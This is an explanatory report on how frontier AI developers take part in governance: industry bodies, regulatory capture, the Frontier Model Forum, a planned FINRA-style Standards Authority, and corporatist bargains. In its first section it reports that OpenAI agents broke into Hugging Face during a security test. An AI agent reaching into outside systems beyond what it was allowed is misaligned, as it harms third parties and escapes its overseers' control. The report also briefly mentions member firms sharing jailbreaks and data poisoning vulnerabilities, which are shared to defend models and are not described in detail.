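# Industry bodies in AI governance: how developers can be represented without lobbying deciding the rules

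## Why AI developers' expertise and interests arrive together

An industry body is any organisation through which competing firms act together. Banks, brokers, airlines and drug makers all have them, and governments commonly consult these bodies before writing rules for a trade. In artificial intelligence, the central firms are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They know more about their systems than any government does, and they stand to gain or lose a great deal of money from the rules. An official who asks them for knowledge gets their interests along with it, since the same people hold both. The practical problem is how to use their knowledge without letting their interests determine the outcome.

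### What governments need from developers

Unlike outsiders, people inside an AI company know how they built the algorithm, what data went into it and what came out. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying, made this point in 2023, when four AI developers formed their first joint organisation. "Regulators will always be behind," he told Confino in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*.

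The gap between what developers and outsiders know about a model is widest before its release. A developer can train a model and use it internally before the public sees it, and the version that later goes on sale has safeguards that hide some of what the model can do. Government testers can examine the model without those safeguards only if the developer gives them access.

Accidents are similar. In July 2026, during a security test, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, according to the technical report it issued in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) notes that OpenAI also gave details of how the agents had coordinated.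 No regulator could have reconstructed these events from the outside.

Developers also often supply the measures used to judge AI systems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and measure them partly by perplexity, a figure for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI holds such figures for models that nobody else can inspect, and it promised to publish them. This is a real contribution, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out that outsiders cannot check the figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A regulator who adopted the measure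 today would be relying on one competitor's design.

Governments can build some of this capacity themselves. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that some of the people planning a new industry standards body doubt the center has the resources for the job. They may be right, but the doubt also serves their interests, because a weak public tester leaves more room for a private one.

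### What developers gain from shaping the rules

A developer saves money and time when a rule is weak or absent. Less obviously, it can also gain from a strict rule that hurts its competitors more. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often want regulation, such as licensing, because it keeps newcomers out. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that commentators on AI usually have Stigler's argument in mind, while the later academic literature also covers companies that lobby to weaken rules.

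Both suspicions are raised about AI companies. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post about the voluntary safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, makes the Stigler argument. The signatories already run the safety teams and outside evaluations that the accord covers, so if Congress later turned it into law, smaller developers would bear the full cost of catching up. The same post reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the companies' safety campaign a "moat" strategy against competitors. This doesn't prove that the companies had such a plan, but the incentive exists either way, and someone sincerely concerned about safety could easily recommend the same rule as someone trying to hold back competitors.

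Early access to policymakers is an advantage in itself. On 4 August 2026 the White House convened OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to work out how it would treat frontier models. Nolan reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about a rulebook that Washington was keeping private. Industry also has more lobbyists than other groups. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry organisations had hired 85% of them.

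### Representation and capture

Industry influence on policymakers can lead to regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues define capture as occurring only when that influence results in a policy that goes against the public interest. Their definition excludes bad rules that officials came up with on their own and good rules that industry successfully lobbied for.

From its creation in 1938 to 1971, the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that licensed American airlines, did not allow a single new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) to start up. This protected the established airlines and denied passengers the benefit of more competition. Stigler used that record to argue that an industry with enough political influence will get the state to shut out its competitors.

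On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI framework. The timing was shrewd. Khan (2026) observed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the document came out the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the week that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders, while Washington was still searching for an approach. OpenAI plainly had an interest in the outcome, but everyone knew the proposal was OpenAI's, anyone could read it, Khan published a commentary on it sixteen days later, and Congress remained free to ignore it. This is legitimate representation, because an interested party argued its case openly to people who kept the power to decide. Wei and colleagues go further and call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of what companies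 are doing.

The definition of capture depends on whether the outcome serves the public, and people disagree about which outcomes do. Wei and colleagues decline to settle that question for AI. They also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, since the company making one may simply prefer a rule that suits it better. Waiting to see whether the resulting law is bad doesn't help anyone drafting an industry body's charter. But a charter can govern who meets officials, what information reaches them, and who pays for the research they read.

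There is modest evidence about these channels from Wei and colleagues, who interviewed 17 experts from academia, government and civil society about how AI companies influence American policy. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and measurements policymakers treat as important, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and selective release of information in nine. The experts came from outside industry, so the counts reflect what informed outsiders worry about and don't measure how often any channel has changed a policy. Still, the most common worry was about how the question is framed, which happens before there is a bill to lobby against.

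Fagan thinks policymakers, not companies or their organisations, have the duty to prevent undue influence. That is a fair view of who is accountable, but it is incomplete as a plan because policymakers would have to detect the influence using information that the companies supplied. Wei and colleagues therefore want governments and civil society to build their own technical capacity with non-industry funding.

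### What each kind of body can make a member do

Names are a poor guide to industry bodies. It is more useful to ask what the organisation can make a reluctant member do.

A trade association exists mainly to advance its members' interests with governments and the public. It can collect dues, and its strongest sanction is expulsion. An expelled member loses its voice in the lobbying but can otherwise do business as before. An information-sharing forum has slightly more power over its members, who warn one another about problems such as a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards. The forum can demand confidentiality and cut off a member that receives warnings without sharing any, but it cannot tell that member how to build its product. The Frontier Model Forum, the organisation that prompted Fagan's remarks in 2023, has features of both.

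A standards body writes technical specifications, such as how to run a safety test or what an incident report must contain. Firms can ignore a standard until a large customer, an insurer or a law requires it. It can then bind companies that had no say in writing it, so a seat on a technical committee can give a firm more influence than a lobbying budget.

A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its members and punishes breaches, usually under a public regulator. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers and can fine them or bar them from the industry. These penalties are effective because federal law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

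Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly modeling a planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). But they intend to start it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Without legal backing, such an authority could impose only the penalties its members had agreed to accept, and a member could presumably leave.

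### Free-riding and the employees' statement

Free-riding means enjoying a benefit without contributing to it. A developer that skimps on safety still benefits from the industry's reputation for care, and a firm that pays no dues to an industry association benefits from the looser rules the association wins. OpenAI described the position of a firm that others could free-ride on when it wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards.

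Employees of the companies had already made the general point in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them had signed by the end of July. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

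The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow all frontier AI development. They do not ask for a pause. It is less clear who should begin. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

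Signing the statement took little effort and committed no company to anything, and a leading firm might like a slower race for ordinary commercial reasons. The statement still carries some weight, because its signatories work for direct competitors and agree that the obstacle to slowing down is what rivals would do in the meantime.

### Chronology, July 2023 to December 2026

- 21 July 2023: the White House announces voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, which ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) names as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
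- 26 July 2023: Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announce the Frontier Model Forum.
- 10 July 2025: the European Commission publishes a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act.
- July 2026: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, the best known of the summer's incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems.
- July 2026: employees of frontier developers publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
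- 15 September 2026: OpenAI says that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the White House accord, which National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes as voluntary and without penalties.
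- 30 November 2026: OpenAI calls for agreed limits on superintelligence, and Amodei sets out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).
- 3 December 2026: US officials and the accord's signatories set dates for its audits, internal controls and board reviews, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Five positions

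People who accept that developers have both the knowledge and the motive still disagree about what to do. Their answers fall into five positions.

1. Developers should run their own standards body, because they understand the systems and can revise a standard faster than a legislature can revise a law.
2. The state should license an association to speak for the industry and discipline its members, and should demand restraint in return for that status (political scientists call this arrangement corporatism).
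3. Regulators, developers and outside groups should negotiate the rules together, with the outsiders seeing the same information as the firms.
4. Legislatures and public agencies should write the rules, taking evidence from industry but giving it no share in the decision.
5. Rival developers should not coordinate at all, because a body that can agree on safety can also agree to restrict competition or shut out newcomers.

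OpenAI and Amodei disagree partly about who should make the final decision. Diario TI considered this the main difference between their proposals of 30 November, since OpenAI relies on an agreement among laboratories and Amodei relies on the law. They also disagree about whether firms keep promises that cost them money. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei argues that a single company can endanger the public by retreating from its voluntary commitments. If he is right, an arrangement that most developers honour most of the time does not protect the public well enough.

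A handful of developers can also monitor one another and agree on a safety rule more easily than hundreds could, and they can agree on a lobbying position just as easily. The choice between a joint body and none depends a good deal on which effect is stronger. Anyone who wants a joint body also has to say whether rules about membership, votes, money and disclosure can limit its lobbying, or whether the members will lobby in other ways.

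## A standards body run by the developers themselves

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the best-known case for an industry-funded standards body on 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He thinks AI with all the cognitive abilities of the brain is probably a few years away. Companies would give the body their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival laboratories and European officials, and wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

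### The developers' case

Testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power and people who could earn a great deal building one. Hassabis therefore expected most of the money to come from industry, "in order to attract world-class technical talent" (quoted in eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*, 2026). Recent trouble at the government's own tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives his argument some support, because a government that rules out people who have worked at AI labs will struggle to find anyone who can run the tests. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the center's director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

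A private body could also change its rules quickly. Hassabis would call a model "frontier-class" if it passed certain benchmark thresholds, which the body would keep revising as capabilities improved, according to the extracts in Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. If Congress wrote such thresholds into a statute, it would have to amend the statute to change them. Tests known in advance would also make regulation more predictable for developers. In June 2026 the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call".

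Developers also share a reputation. Sam Altman told a conference in September that people get very scared at any suggestion that some in the industry might not do the right thing. If he is right, one careless developer reduces public trust in the careful ones, so they have a selfish reason to police it. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) describes Google DeepMind and Anthropic making a related argument in Europe, that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, are a way to avoid a "race to the bottom".

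Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, incident reports and evaluations before release, but none had become law by late November 2026, when a lawyer's survey of the field appeared (Tam, in *United States*). The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it stepped in any further (李). On this argument, a private body can fall short of a law as long as it is better than what the companies would do separately while they wait for one.

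Hardly any of these people would choose a purely private body, though. Hassabis wanted federal oversight and, once the tests had been shown to work, a law requiring models to pass them before deployment in the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts his plan with that of Amodei, who wants a federal agency that can block releases from the day it is set up. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

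So the companies are planning a private body while asking for something stronger. Whether that is a good idea depends a good deal on whether the body prepares the way for a law or makes legislators feel they don't need to pass one. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs research at the safety non-profit LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily. But he told people to insist on a clear roadmap to mandatory rules and on independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

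### The Frontier Model Forum

These companies already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, and its record is the best available evidence of what they do together. When its four founders launched it in July 2023, Amodei said that it would coordinate best practices and share safety research, as Campus Technology reported in *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

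The Frontier Model Forum calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit" in *Our mission*. According to the Forum's *Our purpose*, its founders promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds and an executive board to lead the work. They hired Chris Meserole from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, as the first executive director. The founders and philanthropic partners also committed more than $10 million to a fund for independent safety researchers, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*. The fund makes grants and is separate from the Forum's own budget.

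The Longterm Wiki lists it as a 501(c)(6), the category in American tax law for business leagues and chambers of commerce. A tax filing would be a better source, but if the wiki is correct, the status matters because a business league can lobby for its members without the limits that apply to a charity.

The Forum's three stated tasks are to identify best practices, advance the science of AI safety, and help companies, governments and researchers exchange information. Lobbying is not among them, but the Forum does advise governments on rules. Its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, recommends that officials define reportable incidents narrowly and take input from the companies that would have to report. The Forum also asks for deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, and warns against letting voluntary disclosures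 trigger a duty to report.

Each of these recommendations has a sensible reason behind it. A regulator who receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the serious one, and companies will tell one another less if every disclosure can bring in the authorities. But each recommendation would also reduce the members' obligations. An official could easily mistake the brief for neutral technical guidance, and a charter that banned only conventional lobbying would let the Forum publish more briefs like it.

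### What the members share

In March 2025 the Forum's member firms signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the material a model learns from);
- threats, meaning who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how;
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, to mount cyberattacks or to act autonomously.

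The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* contains the same list. A company that receives a warning may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, it can test its own model for the same weakness or generate training data that fixes a known safety gap, but it can't use a competitor's disclosure to build a better product.

Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum has used the material to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, questions that either a legitimate researcher or a weapon maker might ask. Much of this material could have come only from developers. Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, so a company can learn of a problem from a rival's warning instead of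 from an attack.

The exchanges are confidential, and the Forum has set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. As of May 2026, only the six members took part. The Forum planned to bring in other frontier developers first and was still exploring what it might share with governments. Secrecy makes sense for a collection of working jailbreaks, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it does not say how many exchanges took place or describe any particular fix. The agreement also does not seem to require anyone to disclose anything, since the Forum describes it as enabling signatories to share.

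OpenAI said in its launch statement, reprinted in America's Newspapers' *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, that the Forum was well placed to "act quickly". The Forum then took 20 months to reach a voluntary agreement among six companies. Congress was slower, but California wasn't much slower. Its law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026.

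### Cooperation against Chinese rivals

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also begun using the Forum to share information to catch Chinese competitors who were copying their models, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In this kind of copying, called distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers, which is far cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. The three companies forbid distillation of their models in their terms of service.

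There is a safety argument for stopping the copying, because a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. An attempt to extract a model's abilities might also count as a "threat" under the 2025 agreement. But the companies also had a plain commercial motive. Each loses customers to a cheap copy, and each can spot more of the copying if the others describe the suspicious accounts they have found. None of them has to delay a product or give up an advantage over the other two.

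Sharing jailbreaks is similar in this respect. A member that warns the others gives up little and can expect useful warnings in return. Slowing down is much harder to agree on, because a company that delays a model when its rivals don't may lose a good part of the market. The Forum's record shows that fierce competitors can cooperate against a common enemy or on a common technical problem, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would restrain themselves, as a standards authority would need them to do.

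The Forum also can't punish a company for copying another's models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models, and many observers speculated that Moonshot had distilled it from Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Nobody had proved this when Kahn wrote about it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation and hinted at action, since only a government could do much to a foreign company that had never joined the Forum.

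### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Altman and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful, and even David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser and a frequent opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a version that Bessent had helped develop, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in charge. Kahn explains the choice of agency by noting that the SEC is the only federal body with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them.

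But that authority covers the securities business. A president could probably have set up a voluntary testing body by executive order, but forcing AI developers to join it and pay its fines would very likely have required an act of Congress.

The order never came. Stan reports that a draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, while 李 reports that the process stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Both accounts can be true, as Huang has become an informal adviser to President Trump. If Zuckerberg and Huang's opposition was decisive, one part of the industry removed the public supervisor from a body that another part had proposed.

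Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead with the private version. According to 李, the planned Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also spell out how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors.

The working group has considered well-connected people to lead it:

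- Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy;
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden;
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state;
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor.

The group has discussed Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for the role of scientific adviser. Barnes founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The group had not yet formally approached some of the people on its list. The list looks like an attempt to reassure both political parties, and Barnes would bring independent judgement. Few people in this field have no tie to either a developer or a government tester, as Christiano's two posts illustrate.

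The group hasn't decided who can join, whether the Authority will test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the government's center. The group expects to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, although they could come under the standards later if their models reached a threshold that the Authority would set. None of the reports explains what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

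OpenAI is backing another organisation, the Appia Foundation, to create a shared technical language for assessments, as it explains in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that such new organisations don't necessarily solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create them to respond to public concern.

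As of early December 2026, the Authority still appears to be a plan, although some aggregator sites have reported that it has launched. The Information, which broke the story on 24 September, wrote only that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, and there has been no sign since then that they have.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the Authority's three founders, also signed the White House accord, and at the 3 December meeting the accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA. Unless the Authority opens very soon, the three companies will choose their auditors before it has certified any.

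### What FINRA has and a private body lacks

FINRA, the declared model for the planned Authority, is likewise a private non-profit funded by its members. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it licenses brokers, writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. Its board has more public than industry members, and Hassabis wanted an independent majority on the Authority's board too. But the resemblance mostly stops at the source of FINRA's real power, which is a statute, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

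The biggest difference from FINRA is that an AI developer outside the Standards Authority could go on selling its models. FINRA is in practice the only association that satisfies the Act's membership requirement, so a brokerage it expels loses its business with the general public. Hassabis's original plan gave developers a similar reason to join by eventually requiring a pass mark for entry to the American market. The private version lacks that incentive, which ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* noted was the only reason he gave foreign companies to take part.

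FINRA also can't make important rules on its own. It submits a proposed rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and may approve it only if it is consistent with the Act, including the Act's ban on unnecessary burdens on competition. The SEC can also rewrite a FINRA rule. If the Standards Authority set a threshold that covered a rival's open-source model but not the products of the Authority's own founders, the rival would have no public agency to appeal to. It could only sue under antitrust law or complain to the press.

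FINRA's authority to punish its members depends partly on public supervision. The Act expressly requires FINRA to discipline them, but a member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a 2024 case, an appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation would then be using government power without supervision.

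A private authority could copy some of this by contract, and a court would probably enforce a member's promise to pay fines. But a company that expected to break the rules would bargain for low fines. Competition law also limits how rivals may act together against a defector, which is why the industry is interested in an antitrust exemption. A few industries have disciplined their members without a law like the Exchange Act, though the nuclear power industry has done this much better than the chemical industry.

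A standards body needs access to information about its members. FINRA can demand a member's records and testimony, and it can expel anyone who refuses. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that outside testers of AI models currently get access only when a developer allows it, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. They suggest that developers commit both money and access for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. A private body could write that commitment into its membership agreement on its first day, which would be a good test of whether the founders are serious.

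Nguyen and colleagues also point to two problems that FINRA never had. First, a body that tested every laboratory's unreleased models would soon hold national security secrets, which FINRA's examiners don't produce, and would attract foreign spies. Second, the science of testing frontier models isn't settled, so nobody can yet certify that a model is safe with the same confidence that an examiner can check whether a brokerage kept its clients' money separate. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore rather certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring than a single test result.

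Legal powers don't guarantee that a regulator will use them. Brad Bennett, once FINRA's head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Such fines would deter Google even less. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which examined FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, while SLCG found at least 13 candidates in public records. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so it has some interest in finding fault, but the count of zero is hard to dismiss.

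American brokers did start with a voluntary association. Under the 1938 law that created its legal framework, brokerages could choose whether to join, but members could refuse outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another, so firms that stayed out found it hard to compete. Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokerages only in 1983. Until then, this legal privilege helped the association keep its members. The planned AI authority has no comparable benefit to withhold from developers that stay out.

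## Corporatism: public status in exchange for discipline

Through corporatism, a government could give an industry body the legal backing that the planned Standards Authority lacks. The state recognises one association as the official representative of a trade, and in return the association moderates its demands and holds its members to whatever it has agreed. Fascist Italy and Salazar's Portugal organised interests this way, which gave corporatism a bad name, but democratic Sweden and the Netherlands also used it after the Second World War.

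### Schmitter's definition

In *Still the Century of Corporatism?*, the American political scientist Philippe Schmitter (1974) complained that "corporatism" often meant no more than "interest-group behavior or systems I do not like". He used the word for one particular way of connecting organised interests to the state. A corporatist country has only a few associations, one per sector, and firms or workers have to belong to the one for their sector. The state licenses, or at least recognises, the associations and gives each a monopoly on speaking for its sector. In exchange, the state gets some control over whom they choose as leaders and what they demand.

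The usual alternative to corporatism is pluralism, in which any number of groups form, compete for members and lobby as they please, and the state licenses none of them. AI lobbying in Washington is pluralist. A developer can belong to the Frontier Model Forum, help found the Standards Authority, back the Appia Foundation and still send its own chief executive to the White House.

Countries have arrived at corporatism in two ways. In what Schmitter calls state corporatism, the government sets up the associations and keeps them dependent on it. He had studied it in Brazil and Portugal, where the authorities also relied on repression and intimidation. In societal corporatism, the associations grow strong on their own, and officials recognise them out of political necessity. This version coexists with competitive elections, and Schmitter's best examples were Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands,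 Norway and Denmark. Streeck and Kenworthy (2005), in *Theories and practices of neocorporatism*, add that post-war democracies let such groups govern their own affairs only if they accepted the primacy of parliament. A democracy that licensed an AI association would have to set the same condition.

Schmitter's definition is an ideal type, which real countries match only in part. He admitted that empirical knowledge of corporatism was in a "lamentable state", and he thought that corporatist and pluralist systems often reached similar results in different ways. His essay is useful for recognising corporatist arrangements, but it gives little reason to expect better policy from them.

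### The bargain

Schmitter later worked out the details with Wolfgang Streeck, a German sociologist. Streeck and Schmitter (2015), in *Wspólnota, rynek, państwo*, the Polish translation of an article from 1985, explain how an ordinary lobby group can turn into a body that regulates its own members. The steps are roughly these:

1. Officials threaten to regulate a sector directly. The firms now want to prevent this, sometimes so badly that they will compromise on other things.
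2. Their association offers to do the regulating itself. It tells officials what its members want, how strongly they want it and what they are likely to do if the talks fail. It also promises that they will comply with a deal.
3. The government gives the association the means to keep that promise. These can include guaranteed access to officials, compulsory membership and dues, authority over members' conduct, and a public task to carry out.
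4. The association applies the deal to the whole sector, including firms that could have done better on their own. The government keeps the power to step in.

Streeck and Schmitter (1985), in *Private interest government*, use that term for an association that carries out a public task by binding its own members, with the state's backing. They offered the idea as a challenge to both market liberalism and state intervention.

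The state gives up some direct control in the hope of cheaper, more effective enforcement. The people who negotiate a rule will also have to enforce it, so they have a reason to notice if it is unworkable. The association's staff know the firms better than civil servants do, and can adapt a rule to an unusual case. But they can also use that discretion to favor firms they are close to.

Members give up the chance of a better private deal in exchange for more certainty about the overall result and a share of it that they consider fair. Streeck and Schmitter compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Associations that deal with each other repeatedly can learn to settle for a tolerable outcome.

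An association can acquire public status even if no law mentions it. Streeck and Schmitter give the example of a standards agency with voluntary membership whose norms the courts later use to decide liability for accidents. This could happen to the planned Standards Authority. If judges began to treat compliance with its testing standard as proof of reasonable care, a developer outside the Authority would have a strong reason to follow the standard, even though Congress had never voted on it.

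All this serves the public only if the sector's interests overlap with everyone else's. Streeck and Schmitter think that this happens more often than people suppose, and that it depends on how the association is organised. In their view, an association helps shape its members' interests as well as representing them. One that covers a whole sector and has a permanent staff may define the members' interest as avoiding a disaster that would discredit all of them, while a narrow group of the same firms might define it as defeating a bill. This is plausible, but any lobby group would say the same about itself, so an official would want to see the association rule against a powerful member before believing it.

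### Pressure from members and from the state

The leaders of such an association have to please the members, who pay for it, and stay acceptable to the state, which gives it its powers. Streeck and Schmitter compare them to Janus, the Roman god with two faces.

Suppose a licensed AI association agreed that no member would use a new model internally until outsiders had tested it. If the leaders enforced this strictly, the company with the most to lose might campaign to replace them, lobby Congress on its own or look for a country with looser rules. After a few such defections, the association could no longer deliver what it had promised the government. If the leaders enforced the rule loosely instead, they would stay popular until an accident revealed that nobody had been enforcing it. The government would then have good reason to take back responsibility for enforcement.

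The bargain can also collapse for reasons its leaders don't control. Voters can elect a party that opposes it, officials can come to resent sharing authority, and judges can find the deal unconstitutional or a breach of competition law. In the United States, trade associations drafted "codes of fair competition" for their industries under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, and the codes became law when President Roosevelt approved them. The Supreme Court unanimously struck the system down two years later in *Schechter Poultry*, partly because Congress had delegated its lawmaking power with so little guidance. A modern scheme would need Congress to set the goals and a public agency to approve each important rule, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for FINRA's rules.

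### When an association can serve more than its members

Systemic requirements are what society needs from a sector to keep functioning safely, and no single firm's interest reflects them. For example, if testers find a dangerous flaw in one company's model, the public needs every company with a similar model to look for the same flaw, even if this means missing a launch date. Each company would like the others to check but would prefer not to miss its own launch date.

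An association can be expected to look after such requirements only under fairly demanding conditions:

- Nearly all the firms whose conduct matters belong to it. Otherwise members lose business to outsiders and want to leave too.
- It can inspect and punish members, and its income doesn't depend on the goodwill of the firm that it is investigating.
- Its members and staff expect to deal with one another and with the state for many years, so a quick gain from cheating costs them something later.
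- It has to bargain with an organised group whose interests differ from its own, or it will pass the costs to people who aren't at the table.
- The state can withdraw the association's recognition and do the job some other way.

Streeck and Schmitter stress the last of these. They argue that the bargain requires a visible threat of direct intervention, which an industry no longer faces once it has captured its regulator. They are less sure about the organised counterpart. A government could encourage one broad association that balances different interests internally (Mancur Olson's encompassing organisation), or have several narrow associations bargain with one another. They wrote in 1985 that political theorists had only begun to study which works better.

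### German accident insurance since 1884

Germany's accident-insurance associations, the *Berufsgenossenschaften*, meet most of these conditions and have lasted more than 140 years. Before they existed, a factory worker hurt on the job usually had to prove in court that the employer or a supervisor was at fault, and most workers couldn't. The Accident Insurance Act of 1884 required employers in dangerous industries to join an association for their trade and pay the whole cost of insuring their workers. In return, the Act protected them from nearly all lawsuits by injured employees.

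The Act also let each association write safety rules and send inspectors into its members' factories. If a firm broke the rules, the association could move it to a higher danger class, which raised its contributions, or add a surcharge if it was already in the highest class. An employer who feared that an inspector would learn a trade secret could ask for a different expert. Workers' representatives could comment on draft safety rules, but the employers ran the associations.

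The state kept a good deal of control. An Imperial Insurance Office supervised the associations, and no safety rule took effect without its approval. The government could also dissolve an association that could not meet its obligations, and the Reich then took over its debts to injured workers.

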